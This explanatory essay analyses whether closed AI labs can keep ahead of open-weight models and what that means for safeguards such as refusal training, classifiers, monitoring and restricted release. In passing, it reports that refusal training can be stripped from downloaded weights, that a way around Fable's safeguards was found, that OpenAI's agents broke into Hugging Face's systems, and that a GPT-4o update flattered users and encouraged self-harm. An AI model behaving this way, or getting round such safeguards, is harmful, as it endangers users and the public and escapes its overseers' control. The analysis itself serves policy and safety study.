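# Can closed AI labs stay ahead of open-weight models, and what follows for safety measures

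## What open-weight models are and what a permanent lead would mean

An open-weight model is a model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls, such as a chat website or a paid interface for programmers. The Chinese Kimi and DeepSeek models are mostly open-weight, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude models are closed. Closed models have so far been more capable. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the hacking ability of models since 2023, and closed models have led throughout, according to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Open-weight models reach a similar level some months later.

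Whether closed or open-weight models reach a capability first matters for safety, because a developer that runs its model as a service can watch for misuse and stop it, while one that has released the weights mostly cannot. This is why people ask whether closed labs can stay ahead, perhaps permanently. But "permanently ahead" is ambiguous, and on its most natural readings, a permanent lead would provide much less safety than the phrase suggests.

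### What the weights are

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next fragment. The weights are the adjustable numbers in that function. Training starts with nearly random weights and adjusts them, over trillions of fragments, until the predictions are good. Further training turns the predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and writes programs. The weights then hold almost everything the model has learned. The program that runs them is comparatively short, and engineers know how to write it. So anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model without further help from the firm that made it.

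The copy is an ordinary but very large file. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI published in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, which fill about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, notes that compression to four bits each reduces this to about 1.4 terabytes, and that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running the model. Anyone can download the strongest open-weight models, but running them takes data-centre machines, owned or rented. Most people download something far smaller. *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, from 华尔街见闻, cites figures from the summer 2026 report by Hugging Face, the main site where developers post models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of all downloads from the site. Those with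 more than 100 billion, which are the models that worries about misuse mostly concern, account for 1%.

Companies and journalists often call such models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with its source code, the human-readable text from which anyone can rebuild and improve the program. Nobody can read a list of trillions of numbers that way. The nearest equivalent of source code would be the training data and training code, which developers usually keep private. For that reason, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) prefer the term "open-weight" in *Beyond the Binary*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares sixteen notable open releases, and none includes the account of its data called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

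Licences also differ. Moonshot's licence for K3.1 Pro lets people use, change, fine-tune and redistribute the model, but a company that sells it to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot (Metro Libre, *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Missing data and licence conditions are serious obstacles for someone who wants to reproduce or audit a model, but they hardly hinder someone who wants to misuse it. Outsiders who lack the data can't rebuild the model from scratch, but they can still alter the copy they have, and the licence's owner can enforce it only against people it can find and sue. Özcan and colleagues mention the allegation that Chinese military projects used Meta's models although Meta's licence forbade it.

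### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

The argument over publishing weights predates the chatbots. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but, citing possible misuse, published only a small version. It released larger versions in stages and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, that November. Meta gave the first LLaMA to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about two weeks someone had posted the weights publicly. Meta then released Llama 2 openly in July 2023, but it was well short of the closed models of its day. It scored 39.9 on a composite of four benchmarks by the research firm SemiAnalysis, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models closed that gap only with Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI, a group that measures AI progress, describes R1 in its running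 list *Open-weight models* as a rival to OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with 2.8 trillion weights, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. The next day, scaling01 (2026) noted in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that, by Moonshot's own figures, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks.

At the end of 2026, three American companies make the leading closed models: Anthropic (Claude Fable 5.2), OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) and Google (Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* compares these models. Most large open-weight models are Chinese, and their makers include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai (the GLM models), Alibaba (Qwen), Xiaomi and MiniMax. American firms such as Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Arcee AI also publish weights,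 and Amazon has now presented its first open-weight model, according to UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup*. But most of the open models above 100 billion weights that American organisations posted in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, as 华尔街见闻 also reports.

The same company can offer both open and closed models. Epoch AI lists Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max as available only through the company's service, while other Qwen models are free to download. A closed model can also become open. Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro as a service from 23 October 2026, promising on its Kimi blog to release the full weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that they came out on Hugging Face. Until the release, Moonshot had the same control over the model that Anthropic has over Claude.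 It can still police its own service, but it cannot control other people's copies or undo the release.

### Safeguards, and which of them need control over access

Some protections are part of the weights. The usual one is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model on examples of harmful requests until it reliably declines them. Another is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot says that it removed cybersecurity data when it trained K3.1 Pro, and that the published version solves 81% of the problems on an internal security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. The difference is modest, and Moonshot measured it itself. Both methods work without control over access, because every copy of the model includes them. Refusal training is the easier of the two to undo, and someone who has the weights can often remove it with little effort.

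Classifiers are separate programs, often small models themselves, that scan what a user sends and what the main model produces, and interrupt the exchange if it falls into a forbidden category. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent blocked questions to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The blocked categories in the later Fable 5.2 include writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw), testing networks by breaking into them, and most biology research. A developer can also retune classifiers after launch or between versions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with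 its predecessor and claims that the protection is as strong as before. A developer could publish its classifiers alongside open weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch them on, and an attacker will leave them off.

Monitoring means keeping records of use and searching them for patterns that no single request would reveal, such as one customer assembling an attack from many innocent-looking pieces. The developer then bans the accounts it finds misusing the model. Both measures require users to have accounts and requests to pass through the developer's machines.

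Restricted release limits who can use a model or its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic, for example, currently releases one underlying model as both Fable and Mythos. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic offers Fable to everybody, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing defensive security or biomedical work must apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the preceding version describes the two as configurations of a single model that differ in their safeguards. If the weights were open, Anthropic could not restrict access this way, because anyone with the file could choose the configuration.

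Finally, a closed developer can withdraw a model, either permanently or until it has fixed a problem. Anthropic pulled earlier Fable and Mythos models because of government directives, according to *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (Gangwar, 2026). Neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government could withdraw K3.1 Pro now, because taking down its Hugging Face page would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

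Of the measures on this list, only refusal training and filtering training data work without control over access. AISI makes the same distinction and adds that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up the other measures.

### Three meanings of "permanently ahead"

Someone who says that closed labs will stay ahead for good might mean that they will have a permanent score lead, with the best closed model always scoring higher than the best open-weight model. They might instead mean that there will be a permanent lag, with open-weight models always reaching each level of capability later than closed ones. The claim that would matter most for safety is permanent containment, which says that no open-weight model will ever have a particular dangerous capability, such as breaking into well-defended networks without human help.

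A score lead or a lag does not imply containment, as a very simple model shows.

Let F(t) be the capability of the best closed model in month t, and suppose that it never falls. Let open-weight models follow exactly L months behind, so that their best capability in month t is

O(t) = F(t − L).

Suppose a dangerous capability requires level c, and closed models first reach that level in month T. Open-weight models have the capability once F(t − L) is at least c, which first happens in month t = T + L. Only closed models have it for the L months before that, and afterwards it stays public. If L = 4, a capability that closed models first have in January 2027 becomes public in May 2027. If L = 12, it becomes public in January 2028.

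| Capability | Closed models reach it | Public if L = 4 | Public if L = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2027 | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| B | July 2027 | November 2027 | July 2028 |
| C | January 2028 | May 2028 | January 2029 |

The four-month value is the average lag that Epoch AI found for the period since January 2026. The twelve-month value is generous to the closed labs by that standard, but it matches Epoch's upper estimate, from August 2025, of how long frontier performance takes to reach models that fit on consumer graphics cards.

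Closed labs look unbeatable in the last column of the table, because they acquire capability C on the day open-weight models acquire capability A. The difference in scores is F(t) − F(t − L), or what the frontier has gained in the last L months. If the frontier gains one point a month and the lag is twelve months, closed models lead by twelve points for as long as that progress continues. Both the score lead and the lag are permanent, but every capability in the table still becomes public.

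Even if the closed labs' lead keeps growing, a finite lag only delays the public release of each capability. If the lag were four months in January 2027 and doubled every year, a capability the closed labs reached in January 2027 would be public in May 2027, one from January 2028 in September 2028, and one from January 2029 in May 2030. Containment requires that some capability never become public. That happens only if followers run out of resources before they reach it, if everyone who reaches it declines to publish or is forbidden to, or if the models they publish lack the capability and it cannot easily be restored. In each case, the closed labs must also prevent theft of their own weights.

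Some dangerous skill might conceivably stay out of public hands even if an open-weight model overtook the closed ones on most ordinary work. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro outscores GPT-6 Astra by 65.7 to 58.2 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of general work at a computer's command line. It trails Astra by 74.7 to 100 on ExploitBench, a security test.

The model is crude. It treats capability as one number, whereas the lag may well differ between writing code and attacking networks. It also doesn't specify when the lag begins. Mythos Preview's jump in hacking ability was on record in April 2026, but Anthropic made a model of that class generally available, with safeguards, only on 9 June. Counting from the general release makes the lag about two months shorter. The earlier date is the relevant one for what AISI calls preparation time, the period in which defenders with access to the strongest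 closed systems can fix weaknesses before others have similar tools. Measured from that date, L is how long the lead gives defenders to prepare.

Even with these complications, a single developer can raise O(t), because it stands for the best open-weight model from any developer anywhere. It never falls, because nobody can recall published weights. Containing a capability therefore requires everyone able to release it to refrain indefinitely, since a single release ends the containment.

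## The case that closed labs' safeguards depend on their lead

A closed lab may train its model to refuse dangerous requests, screen every exchange, monitor its accounts and vet everyone who wants the most dangerous abilities. But once someone else publishes the weights of an equally capable model, a person the lab has turned away can use that model instead. If attackers can switch like this, a closed lab's safeguards protect the public from a dangerous capability only while closed labs alone have it.

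### A critique of Amodei's defences

In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. Biological weapons worry him most among the ways people might misuse AI to cause mass destruction. Releasing a plague has so far required the wish to kill and years of training, and very few people have both. A model that could guide an untrained person through the work over weeks or months would remove the need for training.

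Amodei proposes three defences. The first is for AI companies to put guardrails on their models. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to give any help with biological weapons and, because users can find ways around such training, also runs a classifier that blocks dangerous answers. On some models, the classifiers account for close to 5% of the cost of answering users. The second is for governments to require companies to be open about risks, then pass narrower laws once the dangers are clearer. The third is for society to prepare for the diseases themselves, with early detection, air disinfection and faster vaccines.

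The next month a critic on the discussion forum LessWrong argued, in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, that most of these defences fail against an attacker with an open-weight model, and complained that Amodei never mentions open models in nearly 20,000 words. Anyone can download one anonymously, remove the trained refusals and leave the classifier off, and nobody else sees what they ask. The critic still calls open models an important public good and hopes to find an alternative to regulating them.

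Parts of Amodei's plan would still help against open models, contrary to the critic's conclusion. Vaccines and screening of synthetic DNA orders work just as well whether someone designed the pathogen with Kimi or with Claude. Amodei wants governments to make this screening compulsory, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. But he expects little from biological defences, because a pathogen spreads on its own while people have to organise detection and vaccination. For now, he writes, preventive safeguards will be the main line of defence. The critic is right that those offer nothing against open models, so the objection applies to the part of the plan that Amodei relies on most.

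In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei granted that open-weight models potentially carry a higher risk than closed ones, because it is very hard to guard them or monitor their use, and nobody can withdraw them. He opposes banning American businesses from using them, since legitimate businesses are unlikely to misuse them. He asks instead for tighter controls on selling chips to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model), and mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The first two measures would slow the labs that are behind. Testing could stop a dangerous release if regulators had the power to act on the results, but none of the three measures would restore control over a model that is already public.

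The critic extends the argument to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it. However well Anthropic controls Claude, someone else could still run a comparable open model carelessly. This extension is more contested. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) leave loss of control out of the risks listed in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse. The argument is stronger for misuse, because someone intent on misuse actively looks for the least guarded model.

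### The argument, premise by premise

Stephen Casper, who researches safeguards at MIT, has made much the same case in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (2025), and in a paper with O'Brien and colleagues, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, also makes this case and describes open-weight models as having "no undo button". The combined argument runs as follows.

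1. Closed labs' main safeguards work through control of access. They assume, as the LessWrong critic puts it, that "bad actors won't have access to the model weights".
2. Nobody has that control over a comparable open-weight model. Any safeguards outside the weights can be, in Casper's words, "trivially disabled".
3. A determined attacker uses the least guarded model that is good enough for the job.
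4. Open-weight models reach each level of capability within months of closed ones. On the evidence of benchmarks, Casper puts them "just a few months behind".
5. So the safeguards on a closed model protect against a given capability only for a time.

Even people who want more open models accept the first two premises. Tse and colleagues, who wrote their framework jointly for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the open-weight developer Z.ai, say that customer checks, filters and deployment oversight all depend on control that a developer loses by publishing the weights. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), signed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and many other companies, also concedes that developers cannot control weights after releasing them.

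Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to its closed model GPT-4o after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It has no such option with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it published that August, which people now download more than three million times a month.

The letter's signatories reply that closed models are not safe by default either, since intruders can breach them and customers can misuse them. Amodei would agree, at least about customers. But this does not help closed labs. If their safeguards fail in these ways, they prevent less harm during the lead than the first premise suggests, and there is still no reason to expect them to prevent more once the lead is gone.

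The third premise is about how attackers behave, and the best evidence for it comes from people who generate images of child sexual abuse. Casper cites the Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks such images online and has found that offenders prefer open models because they run offline on the offenders' own devices, where moderation and detection are unlikely. So some offenders do choose a model for its lack of oversight. But image generators can be small enough to run at home, so it doesn't follow that someone planning a cyberattack would go to the trouble of running a model a thousand times larger.

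The fourth premise is true of general ability, but the argument depends on its being true of dangerous abilities. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025 only under stricter protections because it judged that the model might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an update that May, DeepSeek's R1 outscored Opus 4 on combined benchmarks, and anyone could download it with minimal constraints. Özcan and colleagues admit that those benchmarks differ from Anthropic's undisclosed risk tests, so R1 may have caught up in mathematics and programming but not in weapons biology.

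A test from August 2025 fits the premise better. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI compared gpt-oss-120b with its best closed model on the practical laboratory knowledge that matters for biological risk. The open-weight model scored only 1.2 percentage points lower, and DeepSeek's and Moonshot's open-weight models did about as well. Answering questions about laboratory work doesn't show that a model can guide a novice through it, but this test at least measured relevant knowledge.

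### Marginal risk

If attackers can switch models, measuring what a closed model's safeguards achieve requires considering the other models attackers could use. Comparing the closed model with and without its safeguards is not enough. The same idea lies behind marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose an attack succeeds 30% of the time with an unguarded closed model, 2% of the time with the same model behind its safeguards, and 5% of the time with the best open-weight model. The attacker uses whichever model gives the best chance. Without the safeguards, that is the closed model, at 30%. With them, it is the open-weight model, at 5%, so the safeguards lower the attacker's chance of success by 25 percentage points. If a new open-weight model later succeeds 28% of the time, the same safeguards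 lower that chance by only 2 points.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model, unguarded | 30% | 30% |
| Closed model, guarded | 2% | 2% |
| Best open-weight model | 5% | 28% |
| Attacker's best chance with the safeguards | 5% | 28% |
| Attacker's best chance without them | 30% | 30% |
| Points the safeguards prevent | 25 | 2 |

In general, if the success rates are u for the unguarded closed model, g for the guarded one and o for the best open-weight model, the safeguards prevent

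max(u, o) − max(g, o).

The lab's safeguards are equally good in both columns, and someone who tested only the closed model would credit them with 28 points each time. In the second column, however, they prevent almost nothing because the attacker can use an open-weight model instead.

By the same numbers, the new open-weight model's marginal risk is 23 points, because it raises the attacker's best chance from 5% to 28%. But if the closed lab had never guarded its own model, attackers would already have had a 30% chance, and the open-weight model would have added nothing. Each developer's marginal risk depends on what the others do, so each has an excuse for adding risk. At the later date, the closed lab could drop its safeguards and truthfully say that it was adding only two points. Amodei already worries that companies will remove their classifiers to save money, and they would find this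 easier to justify once an open-weight model had made the classifiers nearly useless.

Developers do reason this way when they decide whether to publish. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that this ties the decision to a baseline that keeps changing. In the example, open-weight models might climb from 5% to 28% in four releases, at 11%, 17%, 23% and 28%. Each release adds at most six points to what was already public, so each developer could call its own contribution small, but together they add 23. Tse and colleagues also warn that increases that each look acceptable can add up to a large one.

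How harmful an open-weight model looks also depends on which closed model the developer compares it with. Attackers outside the lab can use only the closed model with safeguards, which gives them 2%. An open-weight model at 28% looks much more dangerous than that, but it looks harmless if the developer compares it with the closed model without safeguards, at 30%.

The example assumes that society's defences stay constant. The signatories of the Microsoft letter would object to that, because they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that open weights provide them. For example, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If open models strengthen defences enough, every success rate in the table falls.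 Amodei doubts that this will happen in biology, where he thinks an attacker with a capable model might move quickly while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

### Newer capabilities, convenience and hardware

By the time the open-weight model reaches 28%, however, closed labs will have models capable of worse attacks, and their safeguards will again be preventing about 25 points for those attacks. A closed lab's safeguards are therefore useful for as long as open-weight models lag behind.

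How much protection safeguards on frontier models offer depends on which capabilities do the damage. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A policy with a frontier target deals with the most advanced systems at any given time, whatever they can do. A policy with a fixed-capability target tries to keep a specific capability out of the wrong hands, such as helping a novice hack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage. A smallpox outbreak would be just as deadly even if a newer model could design something worse. Safeguards on frontier models cover the newest dangers, but the older ones remain as dangerous as when the labs first decided to guard against them.

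A more ambitious version of this reply is that whoever controls the strongest models can use them to stop people who have weaker ones. The LessWrong critic quotes an exchange with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of extremely fast AI progress. Kokotajlo grants that a minor lab might publish a model in 2028 that equals the scenario's best from February 2027. He thinks, but isn't confident, that by then an "army of superintelligences" would probably discover any terrorists who used the model to build a bioweapon, and would be able to limit the damage if the terrorists succeeded.

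The critic answers that this would take surveillance of almost everyone who uses open models, which few AI leaders advocate and no country could impose worldwide on its own. Models also already give some early help with bioweapons, while the superintelligent defenders do not yet exist. Toner thinks stronger models can sometimes defend against weaker ones, but counts this as one of many ways to use the time before a capability spreads. Defending with closed models therefore works only if they are far enough ahead when the danger arrives and somebody is already using them for defence.

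A different reply is that many people who misuse AI use the most convenient tool, even if a better one exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove an open model's safeguards, but that highly motivated users remain a concern. In the example, suppose that 1,000 people attempt the attack after the open-weight model has reached 28%, and that 900 of them will only ever use the familiar closed chatbot. With the closed model's safeguards on, 18 of the 900 succeed, as do 28 of the 100 who switch to the open-weight model, for a total of 46. Without those safeguards, 300 of the 1,000 would succeed. The safeguards therefore prevent 254 successful attacks, compared with only 20 if everyone switched.

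This is a good reply for crimes like fraud, where the harm adds up over many small offences, and closed labs' safeguards against those crimes keep most of their value after the lead has gone. The reply fails for attacks so destructive that a single success is a catastrophe, because there would still be 28 successes among the people who switched. Amodei considers a related hope, that a biological attack would take months of work and most disturbed individuals lack the patience. He calls this flimsy protection, since ideologically motivated terrorists often have that patience. Anyone prepared to spend months on a pathogen can presumably spend a few days setting up a different model.

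Avoiding safeguards is also more convenient with open-weight models. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because one professional team can do it and post the result for everyone else to download.

The remaining barrier is hardware. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a great deal of computing power and expertise, and Tse and colleagues conclude that at the frontier the danger comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. A stripped copy needs just as much computing power, because it is as large as the original. The professional team has supplied the expertise, but an amateur still has to rent data-centre machines or find someone who offers the stripped model as a service. Renting restores a little of the control that was lost when the model was published, since the company that owns the machines could ask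 who its customers are and turn some of them away. But it has to choose to do so, and it is much less able than Anthropic or OpenAI to see what its customers are asking the model.

The hardware barrier is also temporary for any given capability. Toner notes that a capability that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later. Epoch AI's estimate is shorter, at up to twelve months. If the largest open-weight models reach a capability after four months, and models that fit on a consumer graphics card reach it after twelve, then the cost of hardware delays people who have only their own computers by up to eight more months, but it doesn't delay a government or a criminal group that can pay for the machines.

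## The case that the lead will last, and what the labs' conduct shows

If closed labs always stay some months ahead, their safeguards will keep protecting people from the newest dangers. Several people who follow open-weight models closely expect the lead to last, and their forecasts are plausible. The labs' behaviour is weak evidence for the same conclusion. A company that expected a free model to overtake it would be unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to building its next model, but most of what the labs are doing would also make sense for a lab that was unsure of its lead.

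### Forecasts of a lasting lead

In August 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the closed frontier was about six months ahead of the best open-weight model. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that this had been true for several years and would probably stay true. He is mostly extending a trend, but he also suggests a reason for the lead. He objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he thought anyone who got hold of leaked algorithms could run a frontier lab. Building a stronger model turned out to take enormous computing power, so people who download today's models can use them but can't improve on them.

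That is true of most users, but less so of rival developers. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, points out that many Chinese labs build on one another's innovations. He still expects them to stay behind, and in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) he calls a lag of six to nine months by far the most likely outcome. He thinks open models would need a fundamental innovation to win, such as a hundredfold fall in training costs.

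By May, Lambert expected American closed labs to draw clearly ahead. In Interconnects AI's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he argues that labs increasingly improve their models by having them practise real tasks, and that people who use Claude Code or Codex at work give Anthropic and OpenAI both the tasks and the feedback. His other reason is that he expected Chinese developers to run into funding difficulties as early as late 2026, and their models to show the effects three to nine months later. So Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong scores in November don't yet count against his forecast.

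What puzzles Lambert is that the gap hasn't grown already, given how much more the top American labs can spend. He wonders whether the reason is that capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so that each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Under that rule, a fixed multiple of compute gives a fixed lead in score. If everyone's compute also grows at the same rate, the lead in time is fixed too:

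lag in years = log(R) / log(G),

where R is the leaders' compute divided by the followers', and G is the factor by which everyone's compute grows each year. If compute grows fourfold a year and the leaders have twice as much, the lag is half a year, and it stays half a year however capable the models become. These numbers are invented, but they show how a lag could hold steady for years. They also show what the formula leaves out. If the leaders had ten times as much compute, the lag would be about 20 months, far longer than Lambert's estimate. Followers with a tenth of the compute would have to be making up most of the difference in some other way, such as distillation or borrowed ideas.

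Amodei also bases his argument on compute. In his statement of 27 July 2026 for Anthropic, he argues that China can make few advanced chips and therefore cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. He says distillation can bring Chinese labs within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it.

This claim only compares countries, so an American company could still publish weights as strong as Claude's. Amodei is describing a lead that the United States could keep with the right policies. It depends on keeping American chips out of China, and he complains in the same statement that smuggling is rampant. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than America's, which suggests he doesn't think the lead is safe.

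The record doesn't clearly support a constant lag either. SemiAnalysis divide the history of language models into eras, each of which begins when a closed lab makes an advance that puts it ahead. Open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up with o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and which started the era of reasoning models. They took only 4.8 months to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which started the era of agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer). SemiAnalysis conclude that the time to catch up halves with each era. Three eras are very few to base a trend on, and SemiAnalysis used different benchmarks for each. If they are right, though, closed labs will keep jumping ahead, but for shorter and shorter periods.

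People have also predicted a widening gap before. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...*, a paper on why scenarios like *AI 2027* should include open models, quotes an earlier forecast that these models would fall further behind because the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances. The paper argues that the gap seems to be closing.

### The argument from conduct

The labs may know better than any of these forecasters, because they can see their own unreleased models. No single author seems to make the whole argument that the labs' conduct reveals confidence in their lead, but parts of it have appeared. Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar* comes closest, saying that the $840 billion valuation OpenAI reached in February 2026 "implies extraordinary confidence" in the company's ability to maintain its pricing power, although Dubach thinks most customers treat models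 as interchangeable and buy on price.

The full argument would be that closed labs' conduct shows they expect to stay ahead, and that they probably will, since they are in the best position to know. They stake enormous sums on future models, pay for safeguards, keep their strongest models from most customers and even call for slower AI development. All of this would be foolish for a company about to be overtaken.

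A lab's conduct is evidence that it is confident of its lead only to the extent that an unsure lab would act differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 labs are confident and 100 are unsure, and that 80 of the confident labs and 60 of the unsure ones restrict access to their strongest model. Learning that a particular lab restricts access should then raise the estimated probability that it is confident from 50% to 57% (80 of 140). If only 20 of the unsure labs restricted access, the probability would rise to 80% (80 of 100).

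| Confident labs that do it | Unsure labs that do it | A 50% belief that the lab is confident becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 80% |
| 80% | 60% | 57% |
| 80% | 80% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% | 38% |

Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Four independent signals, each as strong as the one in the second row, would raise a belief from 50% to 76%. But a single motive, such as the wish to please investors or the government, could produce all four, in which case they might be little better as evidence than one alone.

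A confident lab can also be wrong. Suppose that the lead lasts in 70% of cases where the lab is confident and in 50% of cases where it is unsure. Seeing the lab restrict its model then raises the estimated chance of a lasting lead only from 60% to about 61%. Conduct would be strong evidence about the lead only if unsure labs behaved very differently from confident ones and confident labs were right much more often.

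### Investment and valuations

OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Anthropic went public late in the year and was worth $1.8 trillion after its first day of trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. IBTimes' *Anthropic's 5 Biggest Rivals* puts OpenAI's value at about $1.25 trillion.

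These prices show what investors believe, and investors can't see the unreleased models either. They can also invest without believing that the lead will last. The fund manager Dan Niles, quoted by Asianet Newsable, expects models to become a commodity, and says that if he had to pick one developer to survive this, it would be Anthropic. But pessimists have also been wrong. An Axios writer suggested in early 2025 that DeepSeek could be an "extinction-level event" for venture firms that had bet everything on frontier labs. He now admits that OpenAI and Anthropic have since released much more powerful models and earned far more money.

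Anthropic's spending is better evidence, because the company can't easily reverse it. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Including contracts that Anthropic can cancel or has only planned, the total could almost double. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a newsletter commentary on the share sale prospectus, notes that the company had about $131 billion in hand at the end of June. Most of the rest will have to come from future customers or investors, so Anthropic must be fairly sure that people will keep paying for its models.

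But a lab has to buy compute to stay at the frontier even if it doubts its lead will last, and it may buy more in the hope of pulling ahead. Anthropic could also afford these contracts without a long lead. TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Each model therefore has to be better than the free alternatives for only a few months, as long as another follows it.

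Open models can take over much of the work while closed labs keep most of the revenue. Vercel, a platform that routes requests to many different models, sent more than half of its text to open models in August 2026, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of what customers spent there. Lambert, who wants open models to succeed, writes in Interconnects AI's *Open and closed models are on different exponentials* that he would pay $2,000 a month for today's closed coding tools. Customers like him keep closed labs profitable even if a free model is good enough for everyone else. But Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that many of the heaviest users, who account for much of Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue, have begun to switch to cheaper models.

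Anthropic's prospectus contains signs of doubt as well. The company warns that differences among advanced models "may narrow" and that its safety measures could slow it down relative to less careful competitors. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic also says that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or having its AI build better AI. The risks section fills nearly a third of the document, but Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a long and varied list of risks before going public. A confident company would probably publish most of these warnings too, so they are weak evidence of doubt, about as weak as restricted release is as evidence of confidence.

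### Safeguards and restricted releases

A lab that withholds a strong model loses sales, and if a rival is close behind, it might fear that its customers would go elsewhere. This is the best reason to read restricted release as a sign that a lab is confident in its lead. But a lab that is unsure of its lead has other reasons to restrict release.

A lab that restricts its own model may avoid a much more expensive restriction from Washington. In June 2026, after Amazon told White House officials that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, the government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable and Mythos. Anthropic found the rule so complicated to follow that it pulled both products, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. OpenAI then worked "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol later that month, its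 president told Forlini (2026) in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Restricting a model may also help a lab avoid lawsuits. Anthropic warns investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause.

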